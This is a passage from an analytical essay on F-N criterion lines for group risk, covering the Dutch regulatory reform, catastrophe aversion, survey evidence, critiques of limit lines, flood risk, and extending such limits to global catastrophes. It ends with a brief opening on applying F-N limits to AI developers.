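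The drawback of the reform is that likelihood plays a much smaller part. The size of an attention area depends on how far an accident's effects could reach, and hardly at all on how often the accident would happen. The platform wrote in 2020 that only accidents rarer than once in a billion years would drop out, and officials were still discussing a cut-off of once in 100 million years. Two plants with the same tanks will have much the same attention areas even if one is ten times more likely to explode. Jongejan had contrasted "risk-based" countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, which weigh probabilities, with "effect-based" ones such as Germany, which plan around reference accidents. For group risk, the Netherlands has moved some way towards the effect-based approach.

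The F-N calculation is still an option. Authorities deciding on a permit must still consider the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO, 2020), a factsheet from a fire-service centre, lists three ways to do so. Authorities can use the attention areas, ask the applicant to calculate the group risk, or calculate it themselves by a method that the regulations prescribe. But there is no longer an official line on the graph to compare the result with. Authorities need not consider group risk inside a "risk area", a zone where a municipality clusters hazardous activities.

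Planners used to calculate group risk for each kilometre of a transport route. Attention areas along the national network of roads, railways and waterways for dangerous goods now have fixed widths of 30 metres for fire and 200 metres for explosions. The ministry's 2026 draft would add 300 metres for toxic clouds. That distance is a policy choice. A distance based on how far a toxic cloud could reach would have been at least 4,000 metres, which would have put a large part of the country inside an attention area and required extra deliberation on almost every building plan.

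The same draft would stop fire-safety building rules from applying automatically along 271 sections of road and 51 of railway. Municipalities would decide instead, except for buildings such as hospitals. The draft also clarifies that a municipality must still weigh group risk in areas with stricter building rules. The ministry is aiming for 1 July 2027, although the draft did not yet include the consultation results.

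Carriers remain under separate transport legislation, which the 2024 Act left in force. The government is also revising the network, and on 28 September 2026 it wrote to parliament about its policy choices and next steps (1848.nl, *Vervolg herziening basisnet n.a.v. bestuurlijk traject*, 2026). The new toxic-cloud areas would not restrict carriers. According to the ministry's note, transport that complies with the international rules may continue whatever the type or number of buildings along the route.

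## Is one accident with a thousand deaths worse than a thousand accidents with one?

The usual justification for a criterion line as steep as the Dutch one is catastrophe aversion, the view that one event with many deaths is worse than the same number of deaths in separate events. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it more exactly by comparing two risks with the same average number of deaths. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out, and a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the other.

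One example is the rule that the American President and Vice President don't fly together. Suppose for simplicity that every flight has a 1-in-100 chance of a fatal crash. If the two share a plane, there is a 1-in-100 chance that both die. If they fly separately, the chance that both die falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that exactly one dies rises from zero to 1.98 in 100. The average is 0.02 deaths either way, but the country prefers separate planes because it needs at least one of them alive.

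The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite case in 1968. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available planes has a fatal defect, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different plane, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they travel together, there is a 3-in-4 chance that nobody dies. Each person's risk is 1 in 4 either way, and Schelling thought the family should take the same plane.

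### The harm beyond the death toll

The argument for catastrophe aversion assumes that a disaster does harm beyond the deaths themselves, that this extra harm grows faster than the number of deaths, and that giving extra weight to deaths in large accidents is a good way to account for it. The second assumption is needed because, if the extra harm grew in proportion to the deaths, a thousand accidents with one death each would be just as bad as one accident with a thousand.

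Dread and loss of trust support the first premise well. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues argued in the 1980s that an accident also signals how well people understand and control a technology. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time but did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power. However, this example counts against the third premise. If an accident with no deaths can do so much damage, the damage does not depend on the death toll in any regular way, and a formula based on the number of deaths will miss it.

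The destruction of communities fits the second premise better. Fifty deaths in a village of 500 may close its school and shops, while fifty deaths scattered across a country do not destroy any village. But this harm depends on the share of a community that dies. A plane crash that kills fifty strangers from thirty countries destroys no community, yet it appears at the same point on an F-N graph as the village disaster.

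The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compares a more extreme pair of risks: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die and the certainty that 200 people die. Both average 200 deaths, but Sunstein argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. This is hard to dispute, but we can't infer from it whether 500 deaths are more than ten times as bad as 50.

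Overwhelmed emergency services are the third kind of harm. A region's hospitals may be able to treat 300 burns patients over a year but not in one night. But the death toll already includes patients who die because no bed is free, so giving the toll extra weight would count them twice. Jongejan treats the shortage as a question of preparedness, where planners decide how often demand for help may exceed what the services can supply. They can then reduce the harm by adding beds and ambulances, and compare the cost with the benefit.

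### Equal lives and equal risks

The simplest objection to catastrophe aversion is that a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies in a crowd. Suppose a regulator can afford only one of two measures. The first would eliminate an accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years, saving an average of 0.1 lives a year. The second would prevent accidents that kill people one at a time, saving 0.15 lives a year. If the regulator squares each death toll before averaging, the first measure scores 10 and the second 0.15, so the regulator chooses the first, and on average one more person dies every 20 years than under the second.

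The decision analyst Ralph Keeney found in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that catastrophe aversion conflicts with a preference for sharing risk equally. He assumed that each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's and that society judges outcomes by the number of deaths. He proved that if society also prefers to bring two people's unequal risks closer together while keeping their sum the same, it must be "risk prone" about deaths, which means that it prefers the more spread-out of two distributions with the same average. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out one.

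Sharing a risk equally can raise the chance that several people die at once. Under one policy, Ann certainly dies and Ben is safe. Under another, each has an independent 1-in-2 chance of dying. Both policies cause one death on average, and the second shares the risk equally. But the second also carries a 1-in-4 chance that both people die, which cannot happen under the first.

Let u(1) be the badness of one death, u(2) the badness of two deaths together, and zero the badness of no deaths. The first policy, under which Ann is certain to die, has an expected badness of u(1). The second, with a ½ chance of one death and a ¼ chance of two, has an expected badness of ½u(1) + ¼u(2). Anyone who prefers the second policy must therefore think two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. If badness is the square of the death toll, the second policy scores 1.5 and the first scores 1, so Ann's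 certain death counts as the better outcome.

The same thing happens with smaller risks. If two people's risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of their individual risks. For a fixed sum, that product is largest when the risks are equal, so sharing the risk more evenly always raises the chance that both die.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people near a chemical plant tend to live or die together. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) argue in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that this assumption limits the relevance of Keeney's result to real catastrophes. If Ann and Ben draw lots and only the loser dies, their risks are equal and they cannot both die, so sharing risk equally no longer conflicts with avoiding catastrophe.

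The lottery is fair only beforehand, since afterwards one person is dead and the other is alive. Keeney and Robert Winkler later distinguished fairness in the process from fairness in the resulting deaths, in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985). Someone who cares most about equal outcomes would prefer a single coin toss that kills both or neither, which is also the most catastrophic arrangement.

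### What people choose when researchers ask them

After a fire killed 31 people at King's Cross station in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how much it should spend to prevent deaths. Accidents with ten or more deaths were expected to account for about half of all deaths on the network, so the public's view of large accidents mattered. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes the main study, conducted in early 1994 with 30 focus groups of people who travelled both by Underground and by car.

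The researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% agreed, 67% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. When the participants compared two safety schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, 46% chose the one that prevented small accidents, 23% chose the one that prevented large accidents, and 31% thought them equally good.

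The researchers then asked everyone who preferred one of the schemes how many small accidents the small-accident scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. On average, the group valued preventing a death in a large accident 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later revised this to 0.79 because they no longer trusted simple averages of ratios. If half of a group values one thing at twice another and half does the reverse, the group is evenly divided, but the average ratio is 1.25 whichever thing is the numerator.

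The participants were reluctant partly because they doubted that money could prevent large accidents, whose causes are unique and hard to predict. Someone can doubt this and still think a large accident is worse than its death toll suggests, so the choice between schemes is weaker evidence than the answers to the first question.

The study did find that people valued Underground safety more highly than road safety. Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, attributed the difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility, and wrote that it had "nothing whatsoever" to do with large accidents. British Rail asked experienced decision-makers instead of passengers. In 1994 it set a value of £2 million per death prevented, 2.8 times the road figure, for risks that were already high or that affected many people who had little control over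 them. One reason for the higher value was the potential for catastrophe.

A study of 130 people in England and Wales in 1998 found views similar to those of the Underground passengers. Only 20% thought the possibility of large accidents was a valid reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results of this kind from 1981 to 2012. They classify 13 as showing catastrophe acceptance, three as showing aversion and three as mixed, but the studies differ too much for this count to settle the question. In one, by Keller and Sarin, 53 people had to allocate scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, or leave half the islanders with a 5% risk and the other half with 15%. All but one chose equal risks.

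The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks spread the possible death tolls more, but the difference is tiny (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96). Participants' judgements of which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the experiment is much better evidence that people like equal treatment than that they accept catastrophes.

Rheinberger's 2010 study of road accidents directly tested the trade-off between frequency and size. He assumed that the badness of an accident with d deaths is d raised to some power, and participants' choices implied a power of 0.84. With that power, an accident that kills five people is about as bad as four accidents that each kill one. In follow-up questions, participants said that the authorities should be held accountable for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as a matter of chance.

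The three results that show aversion come from unusual settings. In one, the participants were 22 senior French officials, some of whom may have been thinking of their own responsibility for safety. Another concerned nuclear accidents, which people dread more than road accidents. In the third, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) tested Keeney's argument in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*. They asked 118 people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1-in-100 risk for each of the 100. Of the 118, 100 chose the certain death, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose the independent risks.

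All of these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The wording also changes the answers. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose a programme that would certainly save 200 over a gamble that would save 200 on average. When the same programme was described as letting 400 people die, 78% chose the gamble.

Even a stable preference might not be a good guide to policy. One explanation for catastrophe acceptance is numbing, the inability to feel that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100. A regulator has good reason not to base policy on that inability. The surveys are still a problem for anyone who justifies a steep line by the public's aversion to large accidents, because that justification is a claim about what the public wants.

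A more recent survey on Dutch flood protection, reported in Prevaes's Delft master's thesis *The Cost of Risk Aversion* (2023), found that people became less sensitive to each additional loss as losses grew, overweighted small probabilities, and treated probabilities below 1 in 100 as largely the same. When Prevaes applied these preferences to Dutch flood defences, the best flooding probabilities generally became about ten times lower, at an extra cost of €37 per resident per year.

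The stricter standards came mostly from the overweighted probabilities, and the attitude to large losses favored looser standards, so this is not good evidence of catastrophe aversion. The finding about probabilities is also a problem for F-N limits, because the whole Dutch line for plants lies below 1 in 100, where people apparently cannot tell a frequency of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

Dutch policy was divided on the question. Jongejan points out that the criteria for industrial accidents gave extra weight to accidents with many deaths, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences counted every death equally.

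### A value function or a line

There are two ways to build catastrophe aversion into a rule, and they can give opposite verdicts. One is a value function, which assigns a badness u(n) to an accident with n deaths. The analyst multiplies it by f(n), the frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people, and adds up the results:

Expected disutility = Σ f(n) · u(n)

A hazard's total harm is the sum, over all possible accidents, of each accident's expected frequency times u(n), the harm assigned to an accident that kills n people. If u(n) = n, the total is the expected number of deaths. If u(n) = n², an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. The hazard passes if the total is low enough.

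The other way is a criterion line with a steep slope. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the mathematics. Dividing the curve F(n) by the limit C(n) at every death toll and keeping only the largest ratio gives

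v = max F(n)/C(n)

The hazard passes if v is at most 1, so the test depends only on the curve's worst point relative to the limit. Decision theorists call this type of rule "minimax", because using it to choose between hazards means picking the one with the smallest maximum.

Two invented hazards can be tested against the British line, F(n) ≤ 0.01/n. A depot has one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and is expected 0.00021 times a year. A refinery can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, and its curve is 0.0099/n, just under the line.

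| | Depot | Refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the worst accident | 50 | 1,000 |
| F(50), where the limit is 0.0002 | 0.00021 | 0.000198 |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year, Σ f(n) · n | 0.0105 | 0.074 |
| Expected squared deaths per year, Σ f(n) · n² | 0.525 | 19.7 |

The refinery kills seven times as many people on average as the depot, yet the refinery passes and the depot fails. Catastrophe aversion doesn't explain this, because the refinery's worst accident is twenty times larger than the depot's. Squaring the death tolls makes the anomaly bigger, since the refinery is then about 38 times as bad as the depot.

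The refinery's curve lies above the depot's at every number of deaths except 48, 49 and 50, where it is up to 6% lower. Another value function would therefore rank the depot as worse only if it gave almost all its weight to whether an accident reaches about 50 deaths.

A steeper line has the same defect. Under the Dutch limit of 0.001/n², a hazard whose accidents each kill 50 people fails if they are 5% too frequent. A hazard that follows 0.00099/n² up to 1,000 deaths passes, although its expected deaths are 77 times as high. If each accident's death toll is squared to give large accidents more weight, the hazard that passes is still about 13 times as bad.

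### Combining two plants

The charge of inconsistency arises when a regulator judges two hazards together. Evans and Høj use the line 1/n as the limit on the yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths. In their example, one system has an accident that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year, and another has an accident that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. Both touch the line, so each is just tolerable, and the two together should be just tolerable under their combined limit, 2/n. But the combined frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is 0.11, and the limit is 0.2. For 100 or more deaths the frequency is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02, so the pair reaches at most 55% of its limit.

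If both accidents become 20% more frequent, each system fails on its own, but together they pass at 66% of the combined limit. An owner could therefore make two intolerable plants tolerable by registering them as one. If the regulator instead keeps the limit at 1/n for the combined site, the original systems, which each pass alone, fail together because 0.11 is above 0.1.

Grouping the plants differently does not change their total expected disutility, or whether that total is within the limit, provided that their limits are added together too. Each of the original systems causes one expected death a year. If each has a limit of one, the pair meets its combined limit of two. After the 20% increase, the pair causes 2.4 expected deaths a year and fails. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend minimising expected disutility instead of using lines. Their proposal still allows catastrophe aversion,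 because society can choose a u(n) that rises faster than n.

### Replies in defence of the lines

The most practical reply is that a line need not be the only test. Spouge and Skjong use theirs only to prompt closer study, and a British operator under the line must still pass the ALARP test, so the refinery would face demands for improvements even though it is under the line. This answers the complaint that a line lets bad plants off, but it also means that the ALARP test mostly determines what a plant must do. British inspectors eventually relied on expected deaths for that test.

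Lines on an F-N graph also depend less on the least reliable estimates. With squared tolls, about 95% of the refinery's total comes from accidents that kill more than 100 people, and half comes from the single worst accident. The frequencies of such large accidents usually come from models. An error in the estimated frequency of a 1,000-death accident would change the total, whereas on an F-N graph the reader can see which part of the curve is in doubt. This is a good reason to draw the curve and to be wary of squaring, but expected deaths without squaring are much less sensitive to the largest accidents.

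Another defence is that averaging gives too little protection against very rare disasters. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, showed that standard expected-utility theory limits how much a society may sacrifice to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and that this limit shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Someone who finds this unacceptable may want a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe that no saving elsewhere can offset. But a maximum frequency for accidents above some chosen size would provide that ceiling, and could be used alongside a limit on expected deaths, without a sloping line that applies at every death toll.

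A more fundamental reply is that a limit need not measure badness at all. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) that averages of probability and severity leave out who imposes a risk on whom, and whether those exposed have consented. On this view, a town might have a right not to live under the threat of mass death, however much the plant's other accidents have declined. Rights need not add up across plants as expected deaths do, so the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander found would matter less. But Hansson's reasons apply just as strongly to one neighbour whom a company endangers without consent, so they support a limit on each person's risk at least as well as they support a line that becomes stricter as the number of deaths rises.

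## Can an F-N limit be extended to a million deaths or a global event?

The British or Dutch line can be extended to a million deaths, or to the whole world's population, because the formula works for any number. But the permitted frequencies become so small that nobody could show that an activity meets them. Officials have gone part of the way toward these scales with floods, where one event could kill thousands of people.

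### Floods across a whole country

The Netherlands has about 100 "dike rings", low-lying areas that dikes, dunes or high ground protect from flooding. While the Dutch government was revising its flood standards, it commissioned estimates of how many people floods might kill in each. Analysts had detailed curves for only three areas, so Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant (2011), in *The Use of Individual and Societal Risk Criteria Within the Dutch Flood Safety Policy*, estimated just two numbers per ring: P, the yearly probability of a flood, and m, the average number of deaths if one happens. They then assumed that larger death tolls become exponentially less likely:

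F(n) = P × e^(−n/m)

For IJsselmonde, an island south of Rotterdam, the annual probability of a flood, P, is estimated at 1 in 4,000, and the mean number of deaths, m, at 1,341. The formula then gives a flood that kills 1,000 people or more about once in 8,400 years, and one that kills 10,000 or more about once in 7 million years. The Dutch limit for chemical plants allows an accident with 1,000 or more deaths only once in a billion years, so the island's flood risk is over 100,000 times the limit. A regulator can enforce the limit on a new plant by refusing a permit, but people already live on the island.

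Adding the rings' frequencies at each death toll gives the country's frequency only if no two rings flood in the same event. But one storm can flood several rings, as in 1953, when dikes broke in about 140 places across some ten of today's rings.

Suppose two dike rings each flood once in 10,000 years, killing 1,000 people each time. If they never flood together, the country loses 1,000 people once in 5,000 years. If they always flood together, it loses 2,000 people once in 10,000 years. The average is 0.2 deaths a year in both cases, but a limit line with α = 2 needs a C of at least 200 to permit the separate floods and 400 to permit the joint one.

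Jonkman and colleagues sorted the real rings into five river and coastal systems and assumed, cautiously, that all the rings in a system flood at once. Under that assumption, most of the national risk above 500 deaths came from the area around the lower rivers, which both storm surges and high river water threaten. Their national graph extends to 100,000 deaths, a tenth of a million. They called the results preliminary.

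### A limit for the country, divided among sites

Dutch engineers had already proposed a limit for a whole country. TU Delft describes the formula of the Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year nationwide from one type of activity. σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly toll varies around that average. The committee set k, the weight on σ(N), at 3. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the activity is and who benefits. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living near a factory.

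The Dutch line for plants fits this formula. Suppose the country has 1,000 plants, each with one possible accident that has probability p a year and kills n people. The expected deaths are small compared with the standard deviation, n√(1,000p), so they can be left out. With k = 3 and β = 0.03, the formula becomes 3n√(1,000p) ≤ 3, which gives p ≤ 0.001/n².

The slope of 2 therefore comes from a limit on the standard deviation, and C depends on the number of plants. With 10,000 plants, each would get a C of 0.0001. A limit per site has little meaning without a count of the sites.

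The committee took its values for β from accident statistics, assuming that these show what society accepts. But people may have put up with those accidents because they knew little about the risk or had no choice. This method also can't be used for disasters that kill millions, because few activities have ever caused one and there are no statistics from which to estimate β.

The formula was also demanding for floods. With β = 0.1 and 100 dike rings, TU Delft's textbook example gives each ring a limit of 0.11/n². Jonkman and colleagues calculated that the island of IJsselmonde would need a C of 150, not 0.11 (their exponential formula gives nearer 240). Stronger dikes alone would meet the textbook limit only if they cut the island's flood probability from 1 in 4,000 to less than 1 in 5 million a year.

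Societal risk played a part in the flood standards that the Netherlands adopted in 2017. *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), a report by the Dutch water research institute Deltares, lists three criteria behind them: the economically optimal flood probability, each resident's risk of death, and group risk. Analysts used these criteria, and sometimes other considerations, to work out a required flood probability for each stretch of dike.

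The standards are maximum flood probabilities, so any influence of group risk on them isn't visible. The opening of the Dutch government's bill introducing them, *Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten (nieuwe normering primaire waterkeringen)*, gives a number only for individual risk, stating that nobody's yearly chance of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000.

### The industrial lines at eight billion deaths

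Extending the British line, drawn at α = 1, and the Dutch line for plants gives these yearly frequencies:

| Deaths | British line, 0.01/n | Dutch line, 0.001/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-5 | 10^-9 |
| 1 million | 10^-8 | 10^-15 |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10^-12 | 1.6 × 10^-23 |

Extended to a million deaths, the British line permits one event in 100 million years and the Dutch line one in a million billion years, about 70,000 times the age of the universe.

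The British limit of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years averages 0.01 deaths a year, and so does its extension to eight billion deaths once in 800 billion years. Someone who accepts the limit at 50 deaths, and thinks each death counts the same, therefore has a reason to accept the extended limit. A looser limit that allowed one activity a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone would allow it to cause 8,000 expected deaths a year.

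The Dutch figures are harder to defend in this way. The Dutch line permits 0.001 expected deaths a year at one death and about 10^-13 at eight billion. The harm a catastrophe does beyond its death toll would have to be large enough to justify that gap.

### When the estimate may be wrong

A limit of 10^-12 is only useful if someone can tell whether a hazard is above or below it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

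P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

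A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen in difficult, high-stakes science. American weapons designers expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the decay of one type of lithium, and the test yielded 15.

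Particle colliders are the best-documented case of experts arguing about a limit at this scale. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State could produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists calculated that the probability was below 2 × 10^-9 a year. The British line, extended to the 6.5 billion people alive at the time, would allow 1.5 × 10^-12 a year, so the physicists' bound is about 1,300 times the limit.

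The calculation relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed stars or planets. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected bound was 10^-12 a year, which just meets the extended British line.

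A regulator who took that bound at face value would approve the collider. But the corrected argument depends on a model of how often planets form, among other things. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the collider meets the limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below about 1 in a billion. Nobody could confirm that figure, so in practice the decision would depend on how much the regulator trusted the physicists.

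Ord and colleagues tried a much looser limit on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from its operation. If there were a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the collider would meet this limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without a further argument, though they admitted that nobody has much idea of that probability. The safety report alone was therefore not enough to determine whether the collider met the limit, but this does not mean that the collider was dangerous.

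Nearly any correction to a risk estimate near zero will raise it, because there is almost no room for the true risk to be lower. Some tiny probabilities are still reliable, such as the odds of winning a lottery, because the organisers design the mechanism and can check it many times. Analysts can't check their estimate this way for a disaster that has never happened.

Using several independent arguments makes a safety analysis less likely to be wrong. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis used three arguments about black holes. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that black holes that didn't evaporate would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. The third was that if stable, uncharged black holes could consume the Earth quickly, dense stars would have vanished long ago. Three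 independent arguments, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, would all be flawed in only one in a billion cases. By the same reckoning, about seven would be needed to get near the Dutch line. But arguments are rarely independent, since they often use the same theories.

A very strict limit also favors overconfident estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper on such experiments, notes that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Such a figure would satisfy even the Dutch line at eight billion deaths, while a more cautious expert's estimate of "less than one in a billion" would fail both lines.

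### Death tolls without a stable average

A long record of past disasters does not solve the problem either. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million but the median was 76,000, because a few very large epidemics account for most of the deaths.

To test whether the average is stable, they divided the largest toll by the sum of all tolls so far. If the average is finite, this share should shrink towards zero as the record grows, but it did not. They concluded that the tolls look like draws from a distribution with an infinite average, and said that deaths in wars behave similarly.

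A distribution has an infinite average if its curve on an F-N graph keeps falling with a slope of 1 or less. Their estimate corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. Along such a curve, each tenfold band of death tolls contributes about 2.4 times as many expected deaths as the band below it, so the rarest events contribute the most. The curve will eventually cross any criterion line with a slope of 1 or 2, however high the line starts.

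The average death toll cannot be infinite, since no disease can kill more people than exist. When Cirillo and Taleb capped the toll at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion, the average rose from 4.9 million to about 7 million. The correction depends on the shape of the curve near the cap, where there are no observations.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputed the infinite average. He fitted the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal distribution, whose average is finite, and found that it matched the data well. Cirillo and Taleb's tests gave nearly the same results on epidemics simulated from this distribution as on the real ones. He also found that the estimated slope keeps rising as smaller epidemics are dropped, which is what a log-normal would produce.

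Corral's objection is sound, but it makes less difference to a limit than one might expect. His fitted values imply an average of about 25 million deaths, five times the recorded average. Over half of that comes from death tolls larger than the world's population. His curve also stays flatter than a slope of 1 until the toll reaches several billion. The average therefore depends almost as much on the far end of the curve under his distribution.

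The two kinds of curve differ most at the death tolls where a global limit would apply. Corral's log-normal curve implies that about one epidemic in 400 kills more than a billion people, while the power law he fitted for comparison implies about one in 60. With 72 epidemics in some 2,450 years, an epidemic that deadly would occur roughly once in 14,000 years on the log-normal or once in 2,000 on the power law. The extended British line permits a billion deaths from one activity once in 100 billion years, so natural epidemics are millions of times above it on either curve.

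The British line applies to activities that someone can license, which excludes natural epidemics, but the record of past epidemics matters for any licensed activity that could start one. Suppose a laboratory studies dangerous pathogens, and an escape would cause an epidemic whose death toll follows Corral's log-normal. Under the British criterion for 50 deaths, the laboratory could start such an epidemic at most once in 5,000 years. To meet the extended line at a billion deaths, it could do so at most once in 250 million years. With the power law, the limit would be about seven times stricter. A regulator would have to choose between the two curves using data from 72 epidemics, most of which happened before modern medicine.

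*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) avoids the cap on total deaths by measuring intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year. It estimates a slope of 0.71 from 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold, so a single frequency for the whole record would hide large changes. An epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would have recurred about every 91 years at the rate of that time, but every 400 years at the rate of 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would shrink to 127 years.

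In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues went further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would recur on average in less than 12,000 years, if a vaccine takes a year. The most intense epidemic in their record, the 1918 influenza, killed about 0.6% of the world's population per year. A disease that killed half the world's population within a year would be almost 90 times as intense, so the estimate relies entirely on the curve continuing at the same slope beyond the record.

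The frequency of asteroid impacts is easier to estimate, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of about one large impact in a billion years. If such an impact killed a billion people, its frequency would be 100 times the limit set by the extended British line. Governments fund searches for asteroids, and they did not need a criterion line to decide that a chance of a billion deaths deserved attention.

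### Cut-offs, world limits and steeper slopes

A vertical cut-off replaces the sloping line with an absolute ban on events above some death toll, however rare they are. This can work when something physical limits the toll, such as the amount of gas in a tank or the number of people within its reach. A cut-off is already harder to apply to floods. Jonkman and colleagues estimated that extra dikes inside a dike ring could cut deaths by up to half, but better evacuation left the largest death toll on the curve unchanged because an evacuation can always fail.

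For a global event, a cut-off would ban any activity that could cause the event. Taken literally, it would ban everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil would end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. A ban would therefore need a test of which mechanisms are plausible. There was a theoretical mechanism for a strangelet disaster, so a strict test might have stopped the New York collider, while a lenient one would have left the decision to depend on the physicists' estimate.

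The line could instead stop falling at a frequency that analysts can defend, perhaps one in a million a year. That would make the limit easier to check, but it would allow eight billion deaths at the same frequency as a million, which permits the 8,000 expected deaths a year mentioned above.

For activities that could each kill everyone, a limit for the whole world fits the hazard better than a limit per site. Such activities all endanger the same people, so each person's risk is the sum of the risks from each activity, whereas chemical plants in different towns endanger different people. A thousand such activities, each exactly on the British line, would together have a yearly chance of 1.25 × 10^-9 of killing eight billion people, or ten expected deaths a year.

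The Dutch method of dividing a national limit among sites could in principle start from a world limit, but it gives no single value for that limit. The Dutch national line for industry is 1/n², the sum of the limits for 1,000 plants at 0.001/n² each. The world has about 470 times as many people as the Netherlands. If each group of 17 million people gets its own national line, the world's line is 470/n². If the committee's limit of 100β is multiplied by 470 instead, the numerator C grows with the square of that limit, and the world's line is about 220,000/n². Both calculations scale the Dutch rule by population, but the first gives a line 470 times stricter.

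Somebody would also have to enforce the limit. The Dutch state sets the flood standards and is responsible for meeting them. According to Jonkman and colleagues, nobody could successfully sue the state if it missed the standards for lack of money, but legal standards had still been very effective at setting its priorities. No world body has a comparable role for every activity that could kill millions.

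A steeper slope would express a stronger aversion to global disasters, but it would change few decisions. At eight billion deaths, a line of 0.001/n³ permits a frequency of about 2 × 10^-33 a year. An analyst who cannot show that a risk is below 10^-12 a year cannot show that it is below this limit either. The same activities would fail on paper, and the regulator would have the same evidence.

Ord and colleagues put more weight on testing the argument behind an estimate. They recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that analysts look for independent theories and models that give the same answer. They also want one team to assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second team, acting as devil's advocate, tries to show that there is a danger, with each criticising the other's work over several rounds. They suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common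 accidents against what has happened. An F-N curve suits that check because its left-hand end shows accidents frequent enough to count.

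## Could an AI developer be held to an F-N limit?

A regulator could write an F-N limit for an AI developer in one line, because the formula needs only values for C and α. Checking whether the developer meets the limit would require an estimated frequency for every death toll. For AI, those frequencies come from expert judgement, and a few uncertain steps can make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand.

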